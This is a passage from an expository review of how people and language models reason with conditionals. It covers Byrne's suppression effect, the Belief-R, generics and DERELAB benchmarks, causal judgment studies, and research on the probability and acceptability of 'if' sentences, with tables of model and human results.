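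The reasoning models followed textbook logic on patterns where it conflicts with ordinary judgment. One example is the inference "2 + 2 doesn't equal 5, so if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside," a paradox of the material conditional. The reasoning models rejected inferences of this form 1.3% of the time, while three non-reasoning models that wrote out a chain of thought rejected them 40% of the time. In one case, a Qwen3 reasoning model justified its "yes" by translating the sentences into symbols and applying the definition of the material conditional.

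This is almost the reverse of the 2024 result, in which most models rejected contraposition and the soaked-match inference. The patterns and prompts also differed, so training for reasoning may not fully explain the difference. But it is no longer safe to assume that models don't read "if" as the material conditional.

Ozeki and colleagues also told the models which standard to use. The table shows how often the answers followed textbook logic on the six patterns where it conflicts with everyday judgment. Only one of the six is about "if", and the others involve words like "may" and "must".

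| Model | No standard given | Told to use everyday judgment | Told to use formal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 84% | 48% | 97% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking (reasoning) | 72% | 24% | 99% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think (reasoning) | 67% | 25% | 93% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 32% | 15% | 98% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 34% | 28% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 24% | 44% |

They describe the reasoning models as having a "formalist bias". That is a little harsh, because the basic prompt is just the textbook logic question of whether one statement follows from another. The "everyday" answers also come from the research literature, not from a survey of ordinary people. The Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models seem to use formal logic mostly as a default that an instruction can change. The default is stronger in gpt-oss-120b, which still followed textbook logic about half the time after being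 told not to.

Whether an inference is valid can depend on the logic being used. In a logic of knowledge, it follows from someone knowing something that it is true, but in a logic of duty, it doesn't follow from someone having to do something that they do it. Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, wrote pairs of problems with the same premises and conclusion but different stated rules, so that the correct answer changed. When answering directly, four of five recent models did worse than a baseline that looked only at the stated rules. Turning on reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 4.4% to 88.1%. When the problems left out some of the rules, the models often agreed with one another, but the familiar logic that best matched their answers varied from model to model. Anyone who needs a model to follow a particular logic should therefore specify it and let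 the model reason before it answers.

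## Do people and models withdraw a conclusion when another condition is mentioned?

Nearly everyone accepts modus ponens, and so do recent reasoning models. But in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals* (1989), the psychologist Ruth Byrne reported that one extra sentence can stop most people from accepting it. Models given a similar task in 2024 usually kept their original conclusion. They withdrew it almost as often when the new sentence was irrelevant as when it gave a good reason for doubt.

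### Byrne's library experiment

All of Byrne's participants read the sentence "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library." One group read no other conditional. A second group also read one with an alternative condition, "If she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library." The third group also read one with an additional condition, "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library."

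Participants then learned one fact, for example that she had an essay. They chose which of three statements had to be true: that she would study late in the library, that she wouldn't, or that she might or might not. For two of the four inferences, the question was about the essay instead. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (Dietz Saldanha and Kakas, 2020) lists the results for each group, and the table shows how often participants drew each inference.

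| Conditionals | MP | MT | AC | DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay only | 96% | 92% | 71% | 46% |
| Essay and textbook | 96% | 96% | 13% | 4% |
| Essay and library open | 38% | 33% | 54% | 63% |

Psychologists call this the suppression effect. Mentioning textbooks nearly eliminated the two fallacies, affirming the consequent (AC) and denying the antecedent (DA), but did not suppress the valid inferences. Mentioning opening hours cut modus ponens (MP) from 96% to 38% and modus tollens (MT) from 92% to 33%. All twelve percentages are multiples of one twenty-fourth, so each is probably based on 24 answers, but the main differences are too large to be due to chance.

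Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise can't make a valid inference invalid. A valid conclusion holds in every situation where the premises are true, and a further premise can only rule out some of them. Logical form can't explain the results either, because the sentences about textbooks and opening hours have the same form. People must be using what they know about libraries.

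This result was a problem for psychologists who thought the mind has a built-in rule for MP. Earlier experiments had found that people stop accepting AC and DA when they hear of an alternative condition, which seemed to show that the mind has no rules for those inferences. The same argument would imply that it has no rule for MP either.

A defender of mental rules can reply that participants changed the premises. Taken literally, the sentence about opening hours means that she will study late whenever the library is open, even if she has no work to do. Hardly anyone would say that, so participants probably understood that she will study late if she has an essay *and* the library is open. Nobody told them that it was open, so on this reading MP doesn't apply, and they didn't reject a valid inference.

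This is essentially Mary Henle's defense of human reasoning. Neth and Beller (1999), in *How Knowledge Interferes with Reasoning*, took up her idea and attributed suppression to the background knowledge that people add to the premises. In other experiments, the effect disappeared when the possible answers also covered the second conditional. Perhaps some people who choose "she may or may not" only mean that it depends on the library.

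### Three explanations

People also withhold a conclusion when they think of an extra condition themselves. *A Quantitative Symbolic Approach to Individual Human Reasoning* (Dietz, Fichte and Hamiti, 2022) uses the example "If she meets a friend, she will go to the play." Having too little money is a disabling condition, because it could keep her at home even if she meets the friend. Free tickets are an alternative cause, because they could lead her to go even if she doesn't meet the friend. The terms come from the psychologist Denise Cummins and her colleagues, who found in 1991 that people are less willing to accept MP and MT when a conditional has many disabling conditions, and less willing to accept AC and DA when it has many alternative causes.

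The probabilistic account can explain both Cummins's findings and Byrne's. A disabling condition lowers P(q|p), while an alternative cause makes q more likely when p is false. Suppose the student has an essay to write on 40 evenings out of 100. She studies late in the library on 38 of those evenings and on 6 of the other 60. The table gives the probability of each conclusion in this case and two variations. In the second row, she also goes to the library to read textbooks, so she is there on 36 of the 60 evenings without an essay. In the third, she has no textbooks to read, but the library closes early half the time, so she is there late on only 19 evenings with an essay and 3 without.

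| Situation | MP | MT | AC | DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays only | 95% | 96% | 86% | 90% |
| Essays and textbooks | 95% | 92% | 51% | 40% |
| Library often closed | 48% | 73% | 86% | 95% |

These invented numbers reproduce much of Byrne's pattern. Textbooks weaken AC and DA but hardly affect the valid inferences, while early closing weakens MP and MT. Early closing also makes DA slightly stronger, and DA rose in Byrne's third group too. The fit is worse for MT, which fell as much as MP in the experiment but falls much less here. AC fell slightly in the experiment, by four answers out of 24, but stays the same here.

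A more basic difficulty for the probabilistic account is that Byrne's first group also knew that libraries close, so it is unclear why a reminder would change anyone's probabilities. The likely answer comes from Grice's work on conversation. People expect a speaker to say only what is relevant, so if someone mentions opening hours, they infer that the library may well be closed.

Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen explain the effect with a different kind of logic in *Semantic interpretation as computation in nonmonotonic logic* (2005). They propose that a listener looks for an interpretation on which everything the speaker said is true. On this view, people understand "if p then q" as "if p, and nothing abnormal is going on, then q". They assume that nothing abnormal is going on unless they have a reason to think otherwise. This is called closed-world reasoning. People reason the same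 way when they conclude that there is no train at ten because the timetable doesn't list one.

In Byrne's first group, no premise suggests anything abnormal, so people conclude that the student will be in the library. The sentence about opening hours raises the possibility that the library is closed. People can no longer assume that nothing is abnormal, so they withdraw the conclusion. The same reasoning explains the fallacies. If an essay is the only known reason for being in the library, people infer that a student who is there has an essay. They withdraw that inference if textbooks are mentioned as another possible reason. Such inferences are defeasible, meaning that they are reasonable but new information can overturn them.

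Supporters of mental model theory say that the extra sentence brings a counterexample to mind. Someone who hears about opening hours imagines a student with an essay standing outside a locked library, which shows that the conclusion doesn't have to be true. Similarly, a student in the library with only a textbook is a counterexample to AC and DA. In *Counterexamples and the suppression of inferences*, Byrne, Espino and Santamaría (1999) ran four experiments to test alternative accounts of the effect.

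Byrne's original results don't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the main changes. They differ on whether suppression should come in degrees. On the probabilistic account, people should become less willing to accept MP as early closing becomes more likely. But a counterexample refutes a claim of necessity however rare it is, and closed-world reasoning in its simplest form also gives a yes-or-no answer. A good test would therefore mention opening hours to every participant and vary how often the library closes early.

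Cummins found that acceptance falls as the number of disabling conditions rises. Both the probabilistic account and the mental models account can explain this. The mental models account requires only that people think of at least one disabling condition, which is more likely when they know of many.

Any explanation must also account for the 38% who still accepted MP. Dietz Saldanha and Kakas treat reasoning as a contest between arguments. One argument is that she has an essay, so she will be in the library, and another is that the library may be closed, in which case she won't be there. Neither defeats the other, so people who think of both regard the conclusion as plausible, while people who think only of the first regard it as definite. Stenning and van Lambalgen similarly suggest that people interpret the premises differently, and call for more detailed data to find out how. Both suggestions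 are reasonable, but group percentages can't confirm either.

### Belief-R

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) turned Byrne's experiment into Belief-R, a test for language models. Each problem starts with the two premises of modus ponens (MP) or modus tollens (MT). The model then gets the problem again with a second conditional added, and chooses between the same kinds of answer as Byrne's participants did.

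The researchers used GPT-4 models to write the problems, starting from an existing collection of everyday causes and effects. In one example, Jessica frowns if John whispers to distract opponents, and John does whisper. The added sentence is that Jessica frowns if John spills coffee on the table. The model should still conclude that she frowns, because the coffee is only another possible cause. If the added sentence gives a further requirement, like the library staying open, the model should change its answer to "may or may not".

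Five people labeled each MP problem, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed, about 65% of the total. This left 1,074 problems where a model should revise its conclusion and 670 where it should keep it. Half of each set used MT, and the researchers carried over the labels for these from the MP problems instead of having people label them separately.

The researchers tested about thirty models. Those with more than 6 billion parameters got at least 75% of the original two-premise problems right. Most of the smaller models almost never revised a conclusion. The table shows how the eight largest models did when they answered without writing out their reasoning. The overall score is the average of the other two columns.

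| Model | Correctly revised | Correctly kept | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8% | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.0% | 92.1% | 51.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.7% | 82.7% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9.4% | 88.7% | 49.0% |
| Command R | 12.1% | 80.5% | 46.3% |
| Command R+ | 13.7% | 75.7% | 44.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35.4% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.5% | 55.2% | 34.9% |

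A model that ignored the added sentence and always kept its conclusion would score 50%, and only three of the eight models scored higher. GPT-4 Turbo correctly switched to "may or may not" in 16.8% of the problems that called for it, and it gave a wrong answer in 13.3% of the problems where it should have kept its conclusion. If all of those wrong answers were switches, an additional condition made it only 3.5 points more likely to switch than an irrelevant alternative did. In Byrne's experiment, people accepted MP 58 points less often with an additional condition than with an alternative.

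Wilie and colleagues report that models that are better at revising their conclusions tend to be worse at keeping them. Mixtral shows this trade-off most clearly. We would expect it if models differ in how readily they answer "may or may not" but can't identify when that answer is correct. The trade-off can be avoided, since Mixtral improved on both kinds of problem, to 44.0% and 53.1%, when the researchers asked it to make a plan before solving each one. Asking for written reasoning generally helped the larger models very little.

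Keeping the conclusion may not always be a mistake. The question is what *necessarily* follows if the premises are true, and in classical logic the original conclusion always does, so a perfect logician would never revise and would score 50%. Llama 3 70B came fairly close to this, so its low score for revising could reflect a strict reading of the question instead of a failure to understand how libraries work. But a strict reading can't explain why the models also gave up conclusions when the added sentence was irrelevant.

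People also revise their conclusions less often than the answer key requires. Even in Byrne's third group, 38% of answers kept the conclusion of MP. A model that revised its conclusion every time would get full marks on those problems but would be less like people than a model that did so about 60% of the time.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. No published study seems to have repeated Byrne's full experiment, with its three sets of conditionals and four inferences, on newer models. The reasoning models described in the previous section followed textbook logic by default, so they might well accept MP even when the problem mentions opening hours. Researchers could check whether telling these models to use everyday judgment brings the suppression effect back.

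### Rules with exceptions

In Belief-R, a model has to infer that the extra condition creates an exception, while other tests state the exception outright. Many of these other tests use generics, which are general statements such as "Birds fly" that people accept despite knowing of exceptions. Someone told only that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they should give up this conclusion but still believe that birds fly.

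Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested whether seven open-weight models keep a general belief when given an exception. They asked each model whether a generic statement was true, mentioned an exception, such as penguins, and asked again. Some statements were about familiar things, while others were abstract, such as "Birds have property P". The test included only statements that the model had accepted at first.

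When given an exception, all seven models became significantly less likely to accept a generic, such as "birds fly". With abstract statements, four of them never accepted the generic after an exception. The paper's abstract describes this response as similar to human reasoning, but the paper's own account of human reasoning implies that it is different, since people continue to believe that birds fly after hearing about penguins. A reasoner who gives up the generic because of an exception is treating it as "all birds fly", which is the classical reading.

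The models also changed their answers when the added information didn't justify it. Mixtral accepted fewer than 10% of the abstract generics after being given a supporting example, such as "eagles have property P". Five of the seven models accepted fewer than 20% of the abstract generics after an irrelevant example. Only OpenHermes still accepted more than 85% of each kind of generic after irrelevant examples. One possible cause is that the researchers asked the same question twice in a conversation, which a model could treat as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

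*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) found that models performed much better when asked about each inference only once. The study tested 28 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on twenty patterns of reasoning with generics. One is the Nixon diamond, in which Quakers are pacifists, Republicans aren't, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so nothing follows about whether he is a pacifist. Another involves exceptions that don't affect the conclusion. If dogs are hairy and have four legs, then Fido, a three-legged dog, is still presumably hairy.

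On fifteen uncontroversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus gave the right answer 96.5% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0% and an early version of GPT-4 93.5%. Code Llama 34B had the lowest score, 6.5%. The answers counted as right are those of experts on this kind of logic, and people don't always agree with them. Earlier studies found that people are often reluctant to draw a default conclusion about an individual who, like Fido, is already an exception to another rule.

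Many of the better models became less accurate when they wrote out their reasoning. Among those that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by an average of 11 points, although one version of GPT-4o improved by 17. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read some of the mistakes and found that models had treated exceptions as refuting the generic statement, or had applied strict deduction when the question was about what would be reasonable to infer.

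Another comparison suggests that many models were insensitive to this difference even without written reasoning. The researchers asked models in several ways about simple inferences such as "Cats are cute, Chuck is a cat, so Chuck is cute." On average, the models accepted about 80% of them as reasonable. When asked whether the conclusion followed *deductively*, they said yes about 75% of the time, although the correct answer is no because a generic like "cats are cute" allows exceptions. The rate was about the same when "cats" was changed to "all cats", which makes the inference valid. These averages hide large differences among the 28 models, the weakest of which were very weak. Still, a high score for accepting reasonable inferences is poor evidence that a model treats them as only defeasible.

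### Updates over a conversation

These tests are short, but in practice information often arrives bit by bit. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models in 900 longer conversations. Each conversation starts with some general rules and a hypothesis about a particular thing. New facts then arrive one at a time, and after each one the model is asked whether the hypothesis follows. It can also answer "unknown". The things have made-up names such as "Kitylu", so a model can't rely on facts it learned in training, such as facts about penguins.

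Some conversations are about default rules, which hold unless there is an exception. Others are about inheritance, in which members of a category have the category's properties unless something blocks them. In the conversations about default rules, the model also has to say whether each new fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect.

For cases in which the model had just answered that the hypothesis followed, the researchers compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the hypothesis with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. The table shows the difference in percentage points for six of the ten setups. A large difference means that the model was much more accurate when it didn't have to change its answer.

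| Model | Default rules | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 67 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 1 | 7 |

GPT-5.1 gave up its conclusion about a default rule in only 3.5% of the cases where it should have. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The model fails to act on evidence it already has, whereas the tendency Wason suspected in the selection task affects which evidence people look for.

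Some models seemed to recognize that the evidence counted against their answers but usually kept them. GPT-5-mini correctly classified the new fact as weakening the hypothesis in 95% of these cases but changed its answer in only 20%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. Under this test's rules, a fact that weakens the hypothesis defeats it outright, so keeping the answer was inconsistent, although in everyday speech a weakened conclusion can still stand.

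Some models' judgments of the evidence also depended heavily on the order of the questions. Normally, the first question was whether the hypothesis followed, and the second was how the new fact affected it. Reversing the order lowered Gemma 4 31B's accuracy in recognizing a weakening fact from 97% to 26% and widened the gap for Qwen3-32B without reasoning from 67 points to 82.

Turning on reasoning nearly eliminated the problem for Qwen3-32B, which is the best comparison because the model is otherwise the same. But GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, still had a gap of 67 points with default rules. The test included only two reasoning setups, so it is hard to say how much reasoning helps in general. Sadhu and colleagues also didn't test people, who might find long chains of rules about Kitylus difficult too.

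Models also sometimes withdraw conclusions when they shouldn't. In Leidinger's study, models abandoned generics after being given irrelevant facts, and in DERELAB, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer in response to 36% of updates that had nothing to do with the hypothesis. GPT-5.1 did so less than 1% of the time, but it also kept many conclusions that the evidence had defeated. Models have difficulty telling which facts matter, and the same difficulty will arise when a deployed model has to decide whether an instruction has an exception.

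### Causes that nobody mentioned

Conditions that the experimenter mentioned influenced Byrne's participants, while researchers who study causal judgment test how far people and models allow for unmentioned conditions.

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave four models the same questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. Each scenario describes two independent causes of one effect. In one, high urbanization and low interest in religion can each cause high social mobility. In eleven questions per scenario, the students and the models were told which of these were present and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely another one was. The questions give no probabilities, so there is no single correct answer.

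The researchers fitted the same simple causal model to the answers of the students and of each language model:

P(effect) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w(C₁ + C₂) + w₀)))

Each C is 1 if that cause is present and −1 if it is absent. w is the strength of the two causes, and w₀ represents everything else that affects the outcome. Putting the average fitted values into the formula gives the rough estimates in the last three columns below.

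| | Correlation with people | Effect with neither cause | With one cause | With both causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 23% | 71% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | 6% | 68% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 1% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 32% | 81% | 97% |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | 28% | 78% | 97% |

People apparently thought there was a fair chance of high social mobility even when both stated causes were absent, while GPT-4o almost ruled it out. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro look more human in this column, but their answers agreed with people's less well overall than GPT-4o's did, and the causal model fitted them less well too. So leaving room for other causes isn't enough to make a model's judgments human-like.

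Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than twenty models, using the same human data. This time they described the effect of the causes with a different formula:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Each C is 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it isn't. The number b is the chance that the effect occurs without either cause, and each m is the chance that a cause produces the effect by itself. Someone who assumes that nothing besides the stated causes affects the outcome has an m near 1 and a b near 0. The researchers subtracted b from the average m to measure how closely a person or model kept to the stated causes. Most models scored higher than people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to the maximum of 1. A few scored lower than people when they answered directly, but matched or slightly exceeded the human score when they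 wrote out their reasoning.

Most models also avoided two well-known human biases. Suppose high urbanization and low interest in religion can each cause high social mobility. Someone who knows that social mobility is high and then learns that urbanization is high should think low interest in religion is less likely, because it is less needed as an explanation. People lower their estimate by only about 10 points, while most models lower it by much more. People, unlike most models, also tend to think that one cause makes the other more likely, even though the two are supposed to be independent.

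The values of m and b bear on suppression because they correspond to the two kinds of condition in Cummins's research. An m below 1 allows for disabling conditions, which can stop a cause from working, and a b above 0 allows for alternative causes. A person who already allows for both has less reason to be certain of any of the four inferences. A model that treats the stated causes as complete should accept MP with confidence, and should accept AC and DA when only one cause is stated. But o1 rejected AC and DA every time in Wang and Shi's test, so models may not carry this assumption over from causal questions to logical ones.

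The human results are also hard to reconcile with one another. Stenning and van Lambalgen hold that people assume nothing abnormal is happening until they have a reason to think otherwise, and 96% of answers in Byrne's first group fit that view. But in the causal task, people seem to allow for outside influences without being reminded of them. The answer format may explain the difference. Someone who is 80% sure that the student will be in the library may pick "she will" from a list of three options, but can express that doubt on a scale from 0 to 100.

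Another possible explanation is the slider the students used to answer. It started at 50, which the 2025 paper suggests may have kept their estimates near the middle. If so, the causal model would make them seem to allow for unmentioned causes even if they had never thought of any. The 2026 paper adds that its prompts didn't say whether to ignore other causes, so people and models may have interpreted them differently. An experiment could address both problems by telling everyone how to treat unmentioned causes and having people type a number. Using Byrne's sentences in this experiment would also show whether a reminder about the library changes people's confidence or only the answer they choose.

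## How probable and how acceptable do people and models find a conditional?

Most people rate "if p, then q" about as probable as q given p, as long as p supports q. Their ratings drop sharply when p is irrelevant to q. The ratings of four language models from 2024 also depended on both probability and relevance, but one of the larger models hardly distinguished the two.

### Three predictions for the same cards

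*Conditionals and conditional probability* (Evans, Handley and Over, 2003) reports three experiments in which participants learned how often each combination of p and q occurred and then judged how probable "if p then q" was. Wang, Over and Liang (2022) use one of the sentences as an example in *What is required for the truth of a general conditional?*: "If the card is round then it is red." The experiments tested whether people judge the probability of the material conditional, of q given p, or of the conjunction "p and q", as if the sentence meant that the card is round and red.

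Klaus Oberauer and Oliver Wilhelm ran a similar experiment the same year, which shows how far apart these predictions can be. They used four packs of 2,000 cards, and each card had a colored letter on it. *Putting Inferentialism and the Suppositional Theory of Conditionals to the Test* (Skovgaard Olsen, 2017) gives the numbers for each pack. The last three columns below are the predictions for "If there is an A on a card, then it is red."

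| Pack | A, red | A, not red | Other letter, red | Other letter, not red | Material conditional | Conditional probability | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 95% | 90% | 45% |
| 2 | 900 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 950 | 950 | 99.5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 900 | 900 | 95% | 50% | 5% |

In the first pack, 1,000 cards have an A and 900 of those are red, so the conditional probability is 90%. The conjunction is true of 900 of the 2,000 cards, so its probability is 45%. The material conditional is false only for the 100 A's that aren't red, so its probability is 95%. A's are a tenth as common in the third pack. Someone who goes by conditional probability will still rate it the same as the first, while someone who goes by the conjunction will rate it a tenth as high.

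Most of Oberauer and Wilhelm's participants judged the probability of "if A then B" by the conditional probability (B given A), and a minority judged it by the conjunction (A and B). Evans and colleagues also rejected the material conditional. Half of their participants used the conditional probability, and most of the others used the conjunction. Skovgaard Olsen cites two studies from 2007 that give somewhat stronger support to the hypothesis that people use the conditional probability. In one, 58% of people used the conditional probability and 38% used the conjunction. In the other, 70% used the conditional probability and 18% used the conjunction.

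A theory of what "if" means has to explain why so many people give the conjunction. In the study with 58% and 38%, people who used the conditional probability tended to have higher cognitive ability. That fits the theory of mental models fairly well, since a person who stops at the first possibility, a red A, has in effect pictured a conjunction. But dull materials may also have produced the conjunctive answers, which did not appear when Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2007) used realistic sentences about causes in *The probability of causal conditionals*.

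Over and colleagues ran three experiments on ordinary causal conditionals and on counterfactuals, which are about what would have happened if things had been different. Participants rated how probable each of the four combinations of p and q was, without being given any frequencies. The researchers used these ratings to work out what each hypothesis predicted. The results supported conditional probability and were inconsistent with the material conditional.

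People agree less with one another when asked whether a conditional is true. In a 2013 experiment that Skovgaard Olsen describes, a chip fell from one box into another and a child said something like "If the chip is round, then it is white." Participants judged whether the sentence was true, false or neither. When they knew the chip's shape and color, 38.6% answered in line with de Finetti's table, 35.6% treated the sentence as a conjunction and 13.9% treated it as a material conditional.

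The card packs also make it hard to tell whether people are judging the conditional probability or whether the letter is relevant to the color. In packs 1 and 3, an A makes red more likely, since 90% of the A's are red and only half of the other letters are. In packs 2 and 4, an A makes no difference. People who marked down the sentence because the letter was irrelevant would therefore rate it lower for packs 2 and 4, as the conditional probability hypothesis also predicts.

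### When p has no bearing on q

If Mark's TV works 95% of the time whether or not he is wearing socks, then by the conditional probability hypothesis we should be 95% confident in the sentence "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working." Yet this sentence sounds wrong, unlike "If Mark pulls the plug on his TV, then it will be turned off."

Psychologists often measure relevance by how much p changes the probability of q:

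Δp = P(q|p) − P(q|not-p)

Δp is positive when p supports q and negative when p counts against q. For the socks, it is 0.95 − 0.95, or zero. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn pointed out that Δp ranged only from 0.23 to 0.32 in the causal conditionals that Over's team used. Every p supported its q by a similar amount, so the experiments had little chance of detecting an effect of relevance. Another team included irrelevant antecedents and found no effect, but its materials were again decks of cards, about which people have no expectations.

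Niels Skovgaard-Olsen, Henrik Singmann and Karl Christoph Klauer published a better test in 2016. They wrote 12 conditionals for each of 12 everyday scenarios. In one scenario, Sophia wants a Christmas present for her 13-year-old son Tim, who loves live roleplaying. Tim is more likely to be excited about his present if she gives him part of an orc costume, less likely if she buys him a Barbie doll, and equally likely whether or not she regularly wears shoes. A pretest confirmed that Δp averaged 0.32 for the supporting antecedents, −0.27 for the opposing ones and −0.01 for the irrelevant ones. They also varied how likely p and q were to begin with, so that the conditional probabilities would cover a wide range.

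After exclusions, 348 people remained, and each saw one conditional from every scenario. They first supposed that p was true and rated how probable q was, which gave each person's own P(q|p). On the next page, one group rated the probability that the conditional was true, while another rated its acceptability, meaning whether it would be reasonable to say in the context. Two other groups rated sentences with "even if".

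The two kinds of rating for plain conditionals didn't differ, so the table combines them. The slope is how many points the rating rises when P(q|p) rises by one point. If the conditional probability hypothesis were exactly right, every slope would be 1 and every row would read 0%, 50% and 100%.

| Relation of p to q | Slope | Rating at P(q\|p) = 0% | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports it | 0.78 | 19% | 58% | 97% |
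| Opposes it | 0.60 | 3% | 33% | 63% |
| Irrelevant | 0.42 | 4% | 25% | 46% |

The hypothesis that people judge "if p, then q" to be as probable as q given p works well when p supports q. It works less well when p is irrelevant to q, which is known as the relevance effect. For example, a person who is certain that the television will work, supposing that Mark is wearing socks, gives "If Mark is wearing socks, then the television will work" a probability of only about 46%.

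Individual ratings varied a good deal around these averages. When the antecedent was irrelevant, some people's ratings still rose point for point with P(q|p), while others' hardly rose. The first group seems to judge the sentence about socks exactly as the hypothesis predicts.

For "even if" sentences, such as "Even if Sophia buys Tim a Barbie doll, he will still be excited", the slope was 0.78 whether p supported q, opposed it or was irrelevant. Conditional probability therefore predicts ratings of "even if" better than ratings of "if", although it was proposed as an explanation of "if". Skovgaard-Olsen's team suggests that people who hear a plain "if" assume that p is a reason for q. When it is, they need only consider P(q|p). When it isn't, they lower their rating and give P(q|p) less weight. "Even if" doesn't lead people to assume this, which would explain why its slope stayed the same.

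### Is relevance part of what "if" means?

Probabilists can reply that irrelevance makes a conditional odd to say but no less probable. Grice gave this kind of explanation for the paradoxes of the material conditional. Someone who mentions Mark's socks suggests that they matter, and listeners rate the sentence lower because that suggestion is false.

Skovgaard-Olsen's team answers that such rules of conversation should affect only whether a sentence is acceptable, not how probable it is, but irrelevance lowered both ratings equally. The team adds that probabilists had used the same kind of probability rating as evidence about the meaning of "if" when they argued against the material conditional, so they can't consistently dismiss it as an effect of conversation when it counts against their own theory.

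The second point is a fair demand for consistency. The first is weaker than it looks, because if the two groups gave the same ratings, they may have understood the two questions in the same way. A person asked how probable it is that an odd sentence is true may be partly rating its oddness.

Another version of the pragmatic reply, that shoes and presents lack a common topic, can't be the full explanation. A Barbie doll is clearly on topic when the subject is Tim's present, and people still gave conditionals with opposing antecedents only 63% when they were certain of q given p.

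Skovgaard Olsen reports two later sets of experiments on this question. One used the inference from "p and q" to "if p then q", for example from "Mark is wearing socks and his TV is working" to "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV is working". P(p and q) equals P(p) times P(q|p), so it can't be larger than P(q|p). If people equate the probability of the conditional with P(q|p), they should therefore rate the conditional at least as probable as the conjunction. Most participants did so more often than chance only when p supported q.

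In the other set, participants judged truth as well as probability and acceptability. Relevance strongly affected the probability and acceptability of conditionals but had little effect on whether people called them true. This counts against the strong form of inferentialism, the view that a conditional expresses an inferential connection between p and q and isn't true without one. The results don't fully support the probabilists either, because de Finetti's table described at most about a third of the participants.

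These results seem to fit a middle position best. "If" may signal that p is a reason for q, even though the conditional can be true without that. Similarly, "She is rich but kind" suggests a contrast between wealth and kindness, but it is true as long as she is both. On this view the signal comes with the word itself, so people would respond to it even outside a conversation. Over and Evans, who favor the conditional probability hypothesis, now describe it as confirmed "for many conditionals", which seems about right.

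### Llama and Qwen on the same 144 conditionals

Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, gave Skovgaard-Olsen's scenarios and conditionals to four open-weight models. The models, all released in 2024, were Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the models rated how probable q was supposing p, how probable the whole conditional was, and how acceptable it was. The researchers used a plain prompt, a prompt with three solved examples and, for the two larger models only, a prompt whose examples included step-by-step reasoning. They asked each question five times, and each model's answers were fairly consistent from run to run.

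The table shows average ratings of the conditionals with the plain prompt, combining probability and acceptability. The paper rescales the ratings to run from −0.5 to 0.5, so a rating of 0.19 means 69 out of 100.

| | Supporting p | Opposing p | Irrelevant p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | −0.27 | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.04 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.22 |
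| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.16 | −0.21 | −0.27 |

Like people, all four models rated conditionals higher when p supports q. Three of them scored these conditionals barely above the midpoint of the scale, and only Qwen 72B came close to the human average.

Average ratings can't show whether a model is responding to relevance or to probability, because a p that supports q also tends to make q more probable. Orth and colleagues therefore measured how much each model's rating rose with its own estimate of P(q|p). The slope was 0.65 for Llama 70B, 0.38 for Qwen 7B, 0.35 for Llama 8B and 0.21 for Qwen 72B.

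These slopes are for irrelevant antecedents, where the human slope is also low, at 0.42, so they don't show that Qwen 72B largely ignores probability. When p supports q, Qwen 72B's slope is about 0.35 higher, or roughly 0.56, while Llama 70B's rises by only 0.06. Like people, Qwen 72B relies on probability much more when p matters to q. Llama 70B relies on it to nearly the same extent regardless of how p relates to q, which is closer to the conditional probability hypothesis as stated.

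The difference is clearest for conditionals with a high P(q|p), like the one about socks. The next table shows how many points lower, on a 100-point scale, people and models rated a conditional when p was irrelevant to q or opposed it than when p supported it.

| | Irrelevant p | Opposing p |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | −5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 21 |
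| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47 | 7 |

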